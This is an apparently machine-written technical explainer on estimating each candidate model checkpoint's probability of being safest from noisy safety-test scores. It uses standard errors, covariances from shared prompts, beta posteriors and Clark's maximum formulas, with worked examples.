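# The Probability That Each Candidate Model Is the Safest, Computed from Noisy Evaluation Scores

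## Choosing the safest model from noisy test scores

While training a large language model, the developer periodically saves the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Near the end of training, a team often has several checkpoints good enough to release but will release only one. It can run a safety test that gives each candidate a score. The candidate with the best score may not be the safest, because the scores are partly luck and a second run of the same test might rank the candidates differently. To account for this luck, the team can compute each candidate's probability of being safest, which is the chance that it really is safer than all the others.

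Teams do choose models this way. According to the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI ran safety evaluations throughout the model's training and published results mostly for the final deployed checkpoint. The clearest example of selection is *PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching language models to pick up implied meaning. It saves a checkpoint after every training update, tests them all on the same held-out questions, and selects the one with the highest accuracy. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil-first language model whose developers fixed a selection rule in advance, covering translation, tool use, chat quality and clean results on probes about users in crisis, but no checkpoint met it. They waived one failed item about the model's identity, and the first author later used judgement to choose the release checkpoint.

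A candidate's safety score here is the share of test prompts on which it behaves safely. The test prompts are a sample from the much larger population of prompts people might type. A candidate's true safety is the score it would get on that whole population. Nobody observes this score directly.

Chance affects the measured score in at least two ways. A test may happen to contain a few more of the prompts that checkpoint A answers unsafely than of those that checkpoint B does, and a model's answer to the same prompt can vary because language models usually pick their words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), verdicts on the same prompt flipped between safe and harmful 7.8% of the time even at the most deterministic setting, and 19.4% of the time at a common, more random one. Judging each prompt by a single answer put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong class. Small tests make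 the scores noisier. *TrialJev* (2026), which describes a system that scores patients' eligibility for clinical trials, picked checkpoints by their prediction error on data from 15 patients. In one training run that error ranged from 0.54 to 1.04 across checkpoints, and the paper itself calls the minimum a noisy way to choose.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true value, counting only the error due to chance in the test. It shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a test with sixteen times as many prompts has about a quarter of the standard error.

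Two numbers determine a Gaussian distribution, also called a normal distribution or bell curve: the mean, which locates its peak, and the variance, which is the square of its standard deviation, or typical spread. About two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. A Gaussian can describe a team's belief about a model's true safety, with the measured score as the mean and the standard error as the standard deviation, at least when the team had no strong expectations before the test.

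### Three checkpoints and their ranking

Suppose a team has three candidate checkpoints. It tested A and B on 1,600 prompts each, and each behaved safely on 1,280. C finished training last, close to the release date, so the team had time to test it on only 100 prompts. C behaved safely on 79.

| Checkpoint | Safe answers | Safety score | Standard error | Middle 95% of the Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
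| A | 1,280 of 1,600 | 80.0% | 1.0 point | 78.0% to 82.0% |
| B | 1,280 of 1,600 | 80.0% | 1.0 point | 78.0% to 82.0% |
| C | 79 of 100 | 79.0% | 4.1 points | 71.0% to 87.0% |

The errors in the three scores are independent in this example because each checkpoint got its own random draw of prompts. Real teams often give every candidate the same prompts, as in *PragReST*, so a draw of easy questions raises all the scores at once. Covariance measures how much two errors move together in this way. It can change the answer considerably, and the example leaves it out only to keep the arithmetic simple.

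A point ranking only orders the candidates by their measured scores. Here it puts A and B level at the top and C last. C would still come last if it had given 1,264 safe answers out of 1,600, which would leave its score at 79.0%, or if it had given only 40 out of 100. With 40 out of 100, C would almost certainly be the worst of the three, while on the actual results it may well be the best, but the ranking is the same in both cases.

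C scored one point below the leaders, and the standard error of that gap is about 4.2 points. Two more safe answers would have given C 81% and sole first place. A new set of 100 prompts could easily put it at 83% or 75%.

The tie between A and B at the top is no more informative. They almost certainly differ in true safety, since two separately saved sets of weights will hardly ever behave safely on exactly the same share of all possible prompts, but their equal scores are no evidence of which is safer. The standard error of the difference between them is 1.4 points, so a team that chooses by coin toss could easily give up a point of safety, which means one more unsafe answer in every hundred prompts of this kind.

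Printing the standard errors next to the scores helps, but a reader who looks at the three ranges in the table learns only that they overlap. It is hard to judge by eye how likely each of A, B and C is to rank first, and most people would probably guess wrong. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, note that intervals around model scores are already common, while rankings are usually reported with no uncertainty.

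*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that many apparent differences in rank on leaderboards built from human preferences are not statistically distinguishable. In safety tests, the unstable ranks are mostly in the middle of the table. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models under a range of evaluation conditions. The ranks of the seven models in the middle had standard deviations of 1.30 to 2.57, compared with at most 0.78 for the other six. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) runs six models through the same test with 12 different wordings of the AI judge's instructions. The safest and the least safe model kept their places almost every time, and the reversals occurred among models of similar safety.

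Checkpoints from a single training run tend to resemble one another, so they are probably more like those middle models than the outliers. The comparison is limited, however, because the order in these two studies changed as a result of researchers changing the test or its judge. This is a systematic error, which more prompts of the same kind would not remove and which the standard errors in the table do not include.

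### The probability of being safest

Write $\theta_i$ for the true safety of candidate $i$. Its probability of being safest is

$$p_i = \Pr(\theta_i > \theta_j \ \text{for every other candidate } j \mid \text{test results}).$$

This is the probability, given the test results, that candidate $i$ has a higher true safety than every other candidate. *LITE* (Menet, Hübotter and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity, technically called the probability of maximality, for any set of numbers with a joint Gaussian distribution. The values for all the candidates add up to one, as long as no two candidates can tie exactly.

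With two candidates, the probability that A is the safest is the probability that it is safer than B. With three or more, A must be safer than all the others at once, and multiplying its separate probabilities of being safer than each one gives the wrong answer because the comparisons aren't independent. If A is safer than its score suggested, it is more likely to be safer than both B and C. The exact formulas account for this by integrating over A's possible values.

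Many safety tests count harmful answers instead of safe ones. The only change to the method is then that the minimum replaces the maximum: a candidate's probability of being safest is the chance that its true harm rate is below all the others. Ranking conventions differ, so it helps to check the order of a table's ranking. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* gives rank 1 to the least safe model, whereas *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* gives it to the safest.

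A candidate can have a 99% probability of being the safest of three and still be far too dangerous to release, because the probability compares candidates only with each other. It also describes a belief, since each candidate's true safety is fixed. In Bayesian statistics, where probability measures uncertainty about unknown quantities, "A is safer than B with probability 60%" is an ordinary statement. Strictly speaking, it has no meaning in frequentist statistics, where probability refers to long-run frequencies in repeated experiments. *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods* makes this point about the equivalent statement for medical treatments.

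Some published evaluations of language models already include each model's probability of ranking first. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of coding tests, reports probabilities of 0.57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 86.7%, 0.35 for o4-mini, which scored 86.1%, and 0.11 for third-placed DeepSeek-R1. These add up to slightly more than one because tied models share the better rank. They come from a bootstrap, which redraws the test problems at random thousands of times and counts how often each model wins, so they are not quite the Bayesian probability defined above. They are still much more informative than the ranking alone, in which only three of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models could be separated at the 95% level.

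### Where the idea comes from

The usual starting point is William Thompson's 1933 paper, *On the Likelihood That One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, but the German physician Carl Liebermeister worked out a version of the idea in 1877. *Paradigm lost*, a history of the episode, describes his formula for the probability that a treatment works, given the recoveries in two groups of patients of any size. In one of his examples, 10 of 12 malaria patients on quinine were free of fever after three days, against 2 of 12 without it, and he calculated odds of 1,666 to 1 that the difference was not due to chance. The statisticians of his day wanted a result to pass a fixed threshold, 99.53% in one school and 91.6% in another. Liebermeister thought both numbers were arbitrary and wanted each study to report its own exact probability, so that small studies would get the weight their evidence deserved.

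Thompson's problem was also medical. A doctor has seen some successes and failures with each of two treatments but doesn't know their true success rates. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) reproduces his exact formula for the probability that the second rate is higher than the first, assuming that all success rates are equally likely beforehand. Thompson proposed giving the next patient the second treatment with that probability, so that fewer people would be "sacrificed to the inferior treatment" while the evidence came in. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) identifies this proposal as the origin of trials that shift patients towards the better treatment. Later versions handle several treatments at once and use the probability that each one is the best, which is the definition above with patients in place of prompts.

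The Gaussian part has a separate precedent in psychology. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) models how people compare things such as lifted weights or samples of handwriting. A person's impression of the same item varies from one occasion to the next, and Thurstone described this variation with a normal curve for each item. How often people prefer the first item to the second then depends on the two means, the two spreads and the correlation between the two impressions. The correlation matters because a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, so the two errors rise together, much as the scores of two checkpoints do when they share an easy set of prompts. Thurstone's spread comes from the observer and a standard error comes from the test, but the mathematics of the comparison is the same.

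The quantity now appears in Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best option when every trial is expensive. Menet and colleagues give the example of screening molecules for a drug. A chemist who wants the shortlist most likely to contain the best molecule should choose the molecules with the highest probabilities of maximality, which are not always those with the highest estimated means.

Medical researchers use the probability of being best to compare many treatments across many trials. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* explains that it is usually calculated from simulated draws. If treatment A comes first in 5,000 of 10,000 draws, its probability of being best is 0.5. *Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments* compares clot-dissolving drugs and reports a 51.7% probability that treatment G reduces deaths the most, with 21.5% for E and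 18.3% for B.

### What to report and what to deploy

A developer with scores for three checkpoints has to decide what to report to other people and which checkpoint to release. The report could give a ranking, the scores with their errors, each candidate's probability of being the safest, or some combination of these. Deciding what to report doesn't settle which checkpoint to release, because the candidate with the highest probability of being the safest is not necessarily the best one to release.

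The clot-dissolving drugs show why that does not follow. Treatment G was more than twice as likely as any rival to be the best, yet its estimated effect was close to those of B and E, and the difference was unlikely to matter to patients. The probability of being the best does not measure how large the margin is, or how bad things could be if the favourite is not the best. *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* warns that a treatment can also rank high on this probability simply because there is little evidence about it. This warning applies to checkpoint C, which has had 100 prompts and whose wide curve extends both higher and lower than those of A and B.

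Liebermeister separated the question of whether a difference is real from the question of whether to act on it. In his example, 22% of patients died in one group of 300 and 16% in another, and he calculated a probability of about 97% that the difference was not due to chance. He then imagined that the lower figure came from a barrack hospital and asked whether the town should build another one. With the same probability, he would go ahead if building was easy but wait for more observations if it was difficult and there was no hurry. For the team with checkpoint C, waiting would mean running another 1,500 prompts.

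## Turning safety test results into Gaussian estimates

To calculate each checkpoint's probability of being safest, a team needs a mean for every checkpoint and a covariance for every pair. Both come from a table of results with a row for each test prompt and a column for each checkpoint. A cell holds 1 if the checkpoint behaved safely on that prompt and 0 if it didn't.

### One answer to each prompt

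Write $s_{qi}$ for the cell belonging to prompt $q$ and checkpoint $i$, and $n$ for the number of prompts. The mean $m_i$ is the average of the checkpoint's column, which is just its safety score. If the prompts are independent random draws, the standard error of that score is

$$\mathrm{SE}_i = \sqrt{\frac{m_i(1-m_i)}{n}}.$$

This is the binomial standard error, which is 1.26 percentage points for 800 safe answers out of 1,000. The Gaussian shape comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the theorem to tests of language models.

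### Shared prompts

Checkpoint D behaves safely on 80% of 1,000 prompts, and checkpoint E on 79%. If each had its own random draw of prompts, their errors would be independent and the standard error of the gap would be $\sqrt{1.26^2 + 1.29^2} = 1.81$ points. The probability that D is safer would then be 71%, which is the share of a Gaussian with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1.81 points that lies above zero.

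Now suppose that both checkpoints answered the same 1,000 prompts, with these results:

| | E safe | E unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D safe | 762 | 38 | 800 |
| D unsafe | 28 | 172 | 200 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

The scores are the same as before, but D and E disagree on only 66 prompts, whereas two unrelated models with these scores would disagree on about 326. Most of the sampling error from the choice of prompts therefore affects both checkpoints equally and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The correlation between their errors is 0.8, the standard error of the gap falls to 0.81 points, and the probability that D is safer rises to 89%.

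The general formula for the covariance between the errors of checkpoints $i$ and $j$ is

$$V_{ij} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{q} (s_{qi} - m_i)(s_{qj} - m_j).$$

For each prompt, it multiplies the distance of one checkpoint's result from its average by the distance of the other's. The products are mostly positive when the two tend to fail on the same prompts. With $i = j$ the formula gives a checkpoint's own variance, which is almost exactly the square of its binomial standard error. For D and E the complete Gaussian estimate is

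$$m = \begin{pmatrix} 80.0 \\ 79.0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 1.60 & 1.30 \\ 1.30 & 1.66 \end{pmatrix},$$

in points and squared points. The variance of the gap is $1.60 + 1.66 - 2 \times 1.30 = 0.66$, and its square root is the 0.81 points above. Ten checkpoints would need a list of ten means and a ten-by-ten matrix, which the same formula fills in.

A team with the full table can compute the covariances from it, but an outside reader who sees only scores and standard errors can't. Miller therefore recommends that technical reports also give the differences between pairs of models, the standard errors of those differences and the correlations between scores.

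### Several answers to each prompt

Each prompt has its own probability of getting a safe answer from a given checkpoint. If the team collects $K$ answers to every prompt and averages them, the variance of the checkpoint's score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(m_i) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right).$$

The between-prompt variance $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the probability of a safe answer differs from one prompt to the next. The within-prompt variance $\sigma_w^2$ measures how much answers to the same prompt vary. We can estimate both from $K \ge 2$ answers per prompt. If $\hat p_q$ is the share of safe answers to prompt $q$, then $\hat\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $\frac{K}{K-1}\hat p_q(1-\hat p_q)$ across prompts, and $\hat\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of $\hat p_q$ across prompts minus $\hat\sigma_w^2/K$.

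More answers per prompt shrink only the second part. Suppose that for checkpoint D, which scored 80% on 1,000 prompts, $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.12 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.04. One answer per prompt gives a standard error of 1.26 points. Five answers per prompt reduce it to 1.13, and more answers can't reduce it below 1.10.

The three-to-one split is realistic for at least one kind of test. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* measured both parts on 99 coding problems and found about that ratio for the median model. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed that model's confidence interval by only 14%, and by 23% for the model that gained most. Reruns would have helped so little because, on average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The runs used a fairly low temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, so reruns would probably help more at a higher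 temperature.

On very small tests, the randomness in answers is a serious problem by itself. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random choices. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and the variation was worst on two tests with 30 and 40 questions.

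Repeated answers help much more when a team compares similar checkpoints on shared prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between data noise, due to the choice of questions, and prediction noise, due to randomness in the answers. Pairing the results by prompt can remove most of the data noise, because the checkpoints share it, but the prediction noise remains because each checkpoint's answers are sampled separately.

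Suppose that D and E both have the variances above, and that their probabilities of a safe answer have a correlation of 0.95 across prompts. With one answer to each prompt, the standard error of the gap between their scores is 0.96 points. Five answers to each prompt reduce it to 0.53 points and raise the probability that a model with a one-point lead is actually safer from 85% to 97%. The extra answers reduce the standard error of the gap by almost half, even though they reduce that of each model's score by only a tenth. Similarly, in an example from Miller, going from one answer to ten per question on a 198-question test reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

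To build the covariance matrix from repeated answers, the team uses the same formula as before but replaces the 0 or 1 in each cell with that checkpoint's average $\hat p_q$.

### How unstable refusals are

*The Instability of Safety* gives some idea of the within-prompt variation in safety tests. The paper tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two public test sets. Each model answered every request under 20 configurations (four temperatures with five random seeds each), for 70,080 answers in total. An AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

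A prompt counts as flipped if its label changes at least once across the five seeds. Flip rates averaged 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0, but varied widely between models. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next word, they ranged from 4.9% for Gemma 3 12B to 12.0% for Qwen 3 8B. At temperature 1.0, they ranged from 12.6% for Gemma to 23.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

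A move from refusal to partial compliance counts as a flip, so not every flip is a change from safe to harmful. With all temperatures pooled, 24.9% of prompts flipped under the three labels, 17.8% if partial compliance counted as unsafe, and 11.4% if it counted as safe. Some flips also came from the judge's inconsistency rather than the model's.

The study's advice is to collect one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more than three at higher ones and ten when pooling temperatures. This advice is based only on Llama 3.1 8B. It also addresses a slightly different problem from choosing a checkpoint, because the study measured how many answers it takes for the majority label on a prompt to match the majority label in the full set of answers. If a checkpoint gives a harmful answer to a prompt two times out of five, the majority label is safe, but the checkpoint's true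 safety on that prompt is only 60%. For a safety score, a team should average all the answers and choose $K$ from the two variances.

Miller advises against testing at temperature 0 to remove randomness, unless the model will run at that temperature, because the change alters the model's behaviour and may not reduce the error. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0 every question becomes a certain pass or a certain fail, which triples the between-question variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one random answer per question was already 1/4, so lowering the temperature does not reduce it.

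### Clusters of related prompts

Safety tests often contain the same harmful request in several wordings or languages. A checkpoint that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so ten versions give less information than ten unrelated requests. The correction is to add up the deviations within each cluster $c$ of related prompts before multiplying:

$$V_{ij} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{c} u_{ci}\, u_{cj}, \qquad u_{ci} = \sum_{q \in c} (s_{qi} - m_i).$$

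With one prompt in each cluster, this formula is nearly the same as the earlier one. At the other extreme, suppose 1,000 prompts consist of 100 requests in ten wordings each, and the wording never changes the verdict. The test then has only 100 independent observations, so the standard error of an 80% score is 4.0 percentage points instead of 1.26.

Real tests lie in between. Miller compared the two calculations on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has each mathematics question in many languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

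The correction needs a reasonable number of clusters. If a test has no more clusters than there are checkpoints, the estimated matrix will assign zero error to some combination of the scores, and any probability that depends on that combination will be much too close to 0 or 1.

### What counts as a fresh draw

So far the standard error has described how much the score would vary if the team drew new prompts. It could instead describe how much the score would vary if the team ran the same prompts again. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call a model's performance on the fixed test its benchmark accuracy, and its performance on all similar questions its generalized accuracy. The estimated score is about the same for both, but the standard error differs. NIST, the US standards institute, announced the report under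 the same title, noting that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

With the variances assumed for checkpoint D and five answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.13 points for new prompts and 0.28 points for the same ones. A team that treats the 5,000 answers as 5,000 independent prompts gets 0.57 points, which is too small for new prompts and too large for the same ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* found errors of about this size in practice, with intervals from pooled runs about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

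The choice of which unit to count as a draw can determine whether a ranking looks settled. Neuhof and Benjamini analysed the results of 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with 100 questions from each subject and 100 variants of the prompt. They compared the models three times, changing only the unit they counted as a draw, and the average differences between models were the same each time.

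First they treated each combination of question and prompt variant as a separate observation. This gave 570,000 observations per model, and the 15 models were clearly distinguishable. Then they averaged the results within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as a sample from a larger population of subjects. The models' intervals now overlapped, and three different models could plausibly hold fourth place. Finally they treated the 100 prompt variants as the sample, and the order looked settled again. It stayed settled when they used only 57 variants, so the uncertainty in the second comparison did not come from having fewer units. The models' relative strengths varied more between subjects than between prompt wordings.

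In a safety test, the closest thing to a subject is a category of harm, such as fraud or weapons. If the test covers every category the developer cares about, in the right proportions, the categories are fixed and only the prompts within them are a sample. If they are a few examples of the many ways people could misuse the model, the categories themselves are the draws. A test with eight of them then has only eight independent observations, however many prompts each contains. Checkpoints would look much harder to tell apart, and I think — 

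though it depends on the test — that this second description is usually the more realistic one.

### When almost every answer is safe

The binomial formula for the standard error is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where well-trained models often score. Suppose a checkpoint gives no unsafe answers to 300 prompts. Its score is 100% and the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the team were certain that the checkpoint never fails. But a checkpoint that fails on 1% of all prompts would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} = 0.049$).

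The usual fix is to describe the failure rate with a beta distribution, which only covers values from 0% to 100%. If every failure rate is equally likely before the test, then after $f$ failures in $n$ independent prompts, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is $\mathrm{Beta}(f+1,\ n-f+1)$. With no failures in 300 prompts, the posterior mean is 0.33%, and there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.99%.

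This also changes the comparison between checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint has no failures in 300 prompts and another has one failure in a different 300. The Gaussian calculation gives an 84% probability that the first is safer, because it assigns that checkpoint a standard error of zero. The beta posteriors give 75%. It is better to calculate with the beta distributions themselves than with Gaussians of the same mean and variance, because about 16% of the first checkpoint's Gaussian would lie below a failure rate of zero. For two checkpoints tested on the same prompts, the equivalent is a Dirichlet distribution over the four cells of a table like the one for D and E. The Dirichlet extends the beta to more than two outcomes.

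Clustering also raises the bound on the failure rate. If the 300 prompts are 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the wording doesn't affect whether the model fails, no failures in 300 prompts is only as much evidence as no failures in 30. The 95% bound then rises from about 1% to about 9%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that error bars based on the central limit theorem are usually far too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommends Bayesian alternatives. The number of failures matters as much as the number of prompts. A common textbook rule requires at least ten failures and ten successes, so a checkpoint that scores 99% needs about 1,000 prompts.

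What the prior applies to also matters. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) gives exact formulas for the posterior mean and variance from a table of repeated answers, but it puts a separate uniform prior on each question. If a checkpoint gives one safe answer to each of 300 prompts, the formula estimates its safety at 67%, because a single success moves each prompt's estimate only from one half to two thirds. This doesn't change the ranking when every model gave the same number of answers, because all the scores shrink in the same way. It would badly mislead a team that read the result as a failure rate or compared checkpoints with different numbers of answers.

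### Official guidance

The most recent international guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to run each test item several times and report results with standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent). It also warns that answers vary even at temperature 0, for instance because of how a provider's servers group requests. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* requested comments in early 2026 on a draft guide that includes a section on analysing and reporting results.

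The network also recommends power analysis, which means calculating before the test how many items are needed to detect a difference of a given size. In an example from Miller, a test needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference four times out of five. Detecting a one-point difference, like the one between D and E, would take nine times as many, or about 8,700.

Most of this advice is about tests of what models can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes refusal tests and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so developers have to adapt the advice to safety tests without official guidance. The advice also doesn't include reporting the covariances between models' errors. Without them, a reader of the published scores could not tell whether D's probability of being safer than E was 71% or 89%.

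## Exact formulas for the probability that one Gaussian is the largest

The 71% and 89% for checkpoints D and E come from the same formula, with and without the covariance. The formula is exact for any two candidates. With three or more, the calculation is harder, and the best method depends on whether the candidates' errors are correlated.

### Two candidates

The difference between two jointly Gaussian quantities is itself Gaussian. For candidates $i$ and $j$ it has mean $m_i - m_j$ and variance $V_{ii} + V_{jj} - 2V_{ij}$, so the probability that $i$ is safer is

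$$p_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i - m_j}{\sqrt{V_{ii} + V_{jj} - 2V_{ij}}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below $z$. For D and E the fraction is 1/0.81, or about 1.23, and $\Phi(1.23) = 0.89$.

With two candidates, the one with the higher mean always has the better chance, whatever the variances, because $\Phi(0)$ is one half. Checkpoint A, which scored 80.0% on 1,600 prompts, is safer than checkpoint C, which scored 79.0% on 100 prompts, with probability $\Phi(1/4.19) = 59\%$. If C had scored the same on fewer prompts, this probability would be closer to 50% but still above it.

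Kučera and Zimmermann (2026), in *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form*, use this formula for a rover's wheel, which rests on the highest of several patches of ground whose heights are uncertain. They warn against using a shortcut, the softmax, which converts the gaps between scores into probabilities using a fixed scale. If the means stay the same while the errors grow, the true probability approaches one half, but the softmax doesn't change. A softmax over safety scores would give C the same probability whether it had answered 100 prompts or 1,600.

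### Several independent candidates

Suppose first that we knew C's true safety was exactly 81%. C would then be the safest if both A and B were below 81%. Each has a mean of 80% and a standard error of 1 percentage point, so each is below 81% with probability $\Phi(1) = 0.84$. Their errors are independent, so both are below 81% with probability $0.84^2 = 0.71$.

The same calculation works for any other value of C:

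| If C's true safety were | Chance that A and B are both lower |
|---|---|
| 79% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 81% | 71% |
| 82% | 96% |

We don't know C's true safety, so we average these chances over C's Gaussian curve, giving each value of C the weight that the curve gives it. For any number of independent candidates, with $\sigma_i$ as the standard error of candidate $i$, the average is

$$p_i = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x - m_i}{\sigma_i}\right) \prod_{j \neq i} \Phi\!\left(\frac{x - m_j}{\sigma_j}\right) dx,$$

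where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. For C the result is 35.3%.

This is an integral over a single variable, however many candidates there are, and a computer can evaluate it to many decimal places by adding up a few hundred thin slices. Menet and colleagues point out that most of the computation can be reused across candidates. At each value of $x$, the program multiplies all the candidates' distribution functions together once, then divides out candidate $i$'s. Computing the product for every candidate therefore takes about as long as computing it for one.

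The multiplication inside the integral is valid because it happens at a fixed value of C. Multiplying the overall pairwise probabilities is a different calculation, and it gives badly wrong answers here:

| Checkpoint | Chance of beating each rival separately | Product of those chances | Probability of being safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (B), 59% (C) | 29.7% | 32.3% |
| B | 50% (A), 59% (C) | 29.7% | 32.3% |
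| C | 41% (A), 41% (B) | 16.5% | 35.3% |

The products add up to only 76%. C suffers most from the mistake because its own large error dominates both of its comparisons.

C is the most likely to be safest, even though it has the lowest score and would probably lose a pairwise comparison with either A or B. This can't happen with only two candidates. It happens here because A and B split the cases in which C turns out to be mediocre, while C is safest in nearly all the cases in which it turns out to be very good. This doesn't by itself mean that C should be preferred.

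### Correlated candidates

When candidates have answered the same prompts, fixing the value of one changes what we should expect of the others, and the simple product inside the integral no longer holds. The usual approach is to work with differences. Candidate $i$ is the safest exactly when every difference $Y_j = \theta_i - \theta_j$ is positive:

$$p_i = \Pr(Y_j > 0 \ \text{for every } j \neq i).$$

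The differences are jointly Gaussian, with

$$\mathrm{E}[Y_j] = m_i - m_j, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(Y_j, Y_k) = V_{ii} - V_{ij} - V_{ik} + V_{jk}.$$

The region in which all the coordinates are positive is called an orthant. With two differences it is a quarter of the plane, and with three it is an eighth of the space. With $n$ candidates, the probability that a given candidate is the largest is therefore the probability that an $(n-1)$-dimensional Gaussian falls in an orthant. Connors, Hess and Daly (2012) make the same conversion in *Analytic Approximations for Computing Probit Choice Probabilities* to predict which of several routes or modes of transport a traveller will choose.

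For checkpoint C, both differences have a mean of −1 and a variance of 17.59 squared points. Their covariance is C's variance, 16.59, so their correlation is 0.94. The product of pairwise chances ignored this correlation.

Suppose A and B had answered the same 1,600 prompts, so that their errors had a correlation of 0.8, while C's prompts were still separate. The scores and standard errors would not change, and C would still have a 41% chance of being safer than A and the same chance of being safer than B. But C's probability of being safest would rise from 35.3% to 38.2%, and those of A and B would fall to 30.9% each. If A's score overstated its safety, B's probably would too, so C's chance of being safer than both would be closer to its chance of being safer than one. With a perfect correlation and equal scores, A and B would be equally safe, and C's probability of being safest would reach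 41%.

The covariance between two candidates can therefore change the probability that a third is the safest, even if the third shared no prompts with either. A team needs the whole covariance matrix, including the entries for pairs it isn't interested in comparing.

### Clark's formulas for the larger of two

Another approach is to replace all of a candidate's rivals with one imaginary rival, the best of them, and then use the two-candidate formula. This requires the mean and variance of a maximum. Earlier tables covered only independent variables with equal means and equal variances. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave formulas for any two jointly Gaussian variables.

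Let $M$ be the larger of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, let $a$ be the standard deviation of their difference, and let $\alpha = (m_1 - m_2)/a$. Then

$$\mathrm{E}[M] = m_1\Phi(\alpha) + m_2\Phi(-\alpha) + a\,\varphi(\alpha),$$

$$\mathrm{E}[M^2] = (m_1^2 + V_{11})\Phi(\alpha) + (m_2^2 + V_{22})\Phi(-\alpha) + (m_1 + m_2)\,a\,\varphi(\alpha),$$

and the variance of $M$ is $\mathrm{E}[M^2] - \mathrm{E}[M]^2$. The first two terms of the mean average the two candidates' means, weighted by each one's chance of being the larger. The last term is there because the larger of two uncertain quantities tends to be one that turned out better than expected.

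Both formulas are exact, but $M$ is not itself Gaussian. Clark's recursion treats it as if it were, which makes it possible to compare $M$ with a third candidate, take the maximum again, and so on. Each step also needs the covariance between $M$ and the next candidate:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(M, \theta_3) = \Phi(\alpha)V_{13} + \Phi(-\alpha)V_{23}.$$

For three checkpoints, the calculation can be done by hand. A and B have equal means, so $\alpha = 0$, and the standard deviation of their difference is $a = \sqrt{2} = 1.414$. The larger of A and B has mean $80 + 1.414 \times 0.399 = 80.56$ and variance $1 - 0.564^2 = 0.68$, so its standard deviation is 0.83.

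C has a mean of 79 and a variance of 16.59. It is therefore 1.56 points behind the better of A and B, and the standard deviation of that gap is $\sqrt{16.59 + 0.68} = 4.16$. The two-candidate formula gives

$$p_C \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.56}{4.16}\right) = \Phi(-0.376) = 35.3\%.$$

The exact integral gives C a probability of 35.34%, and Clark's method gives 35.33%. A and B have identical estimates, so they split the remaining 64.7% equally, at about 32.3% each.

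### Where the recursion errs

The method worked well there because A and B are similar. Hennig (2009), in *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables*, finds that a Gaussian fits the distribution of the maximum reasonably well if the candidates are very similar or if one is clearly ahead. The fit is poor when that distribution has several peaks or is strongly skewed.

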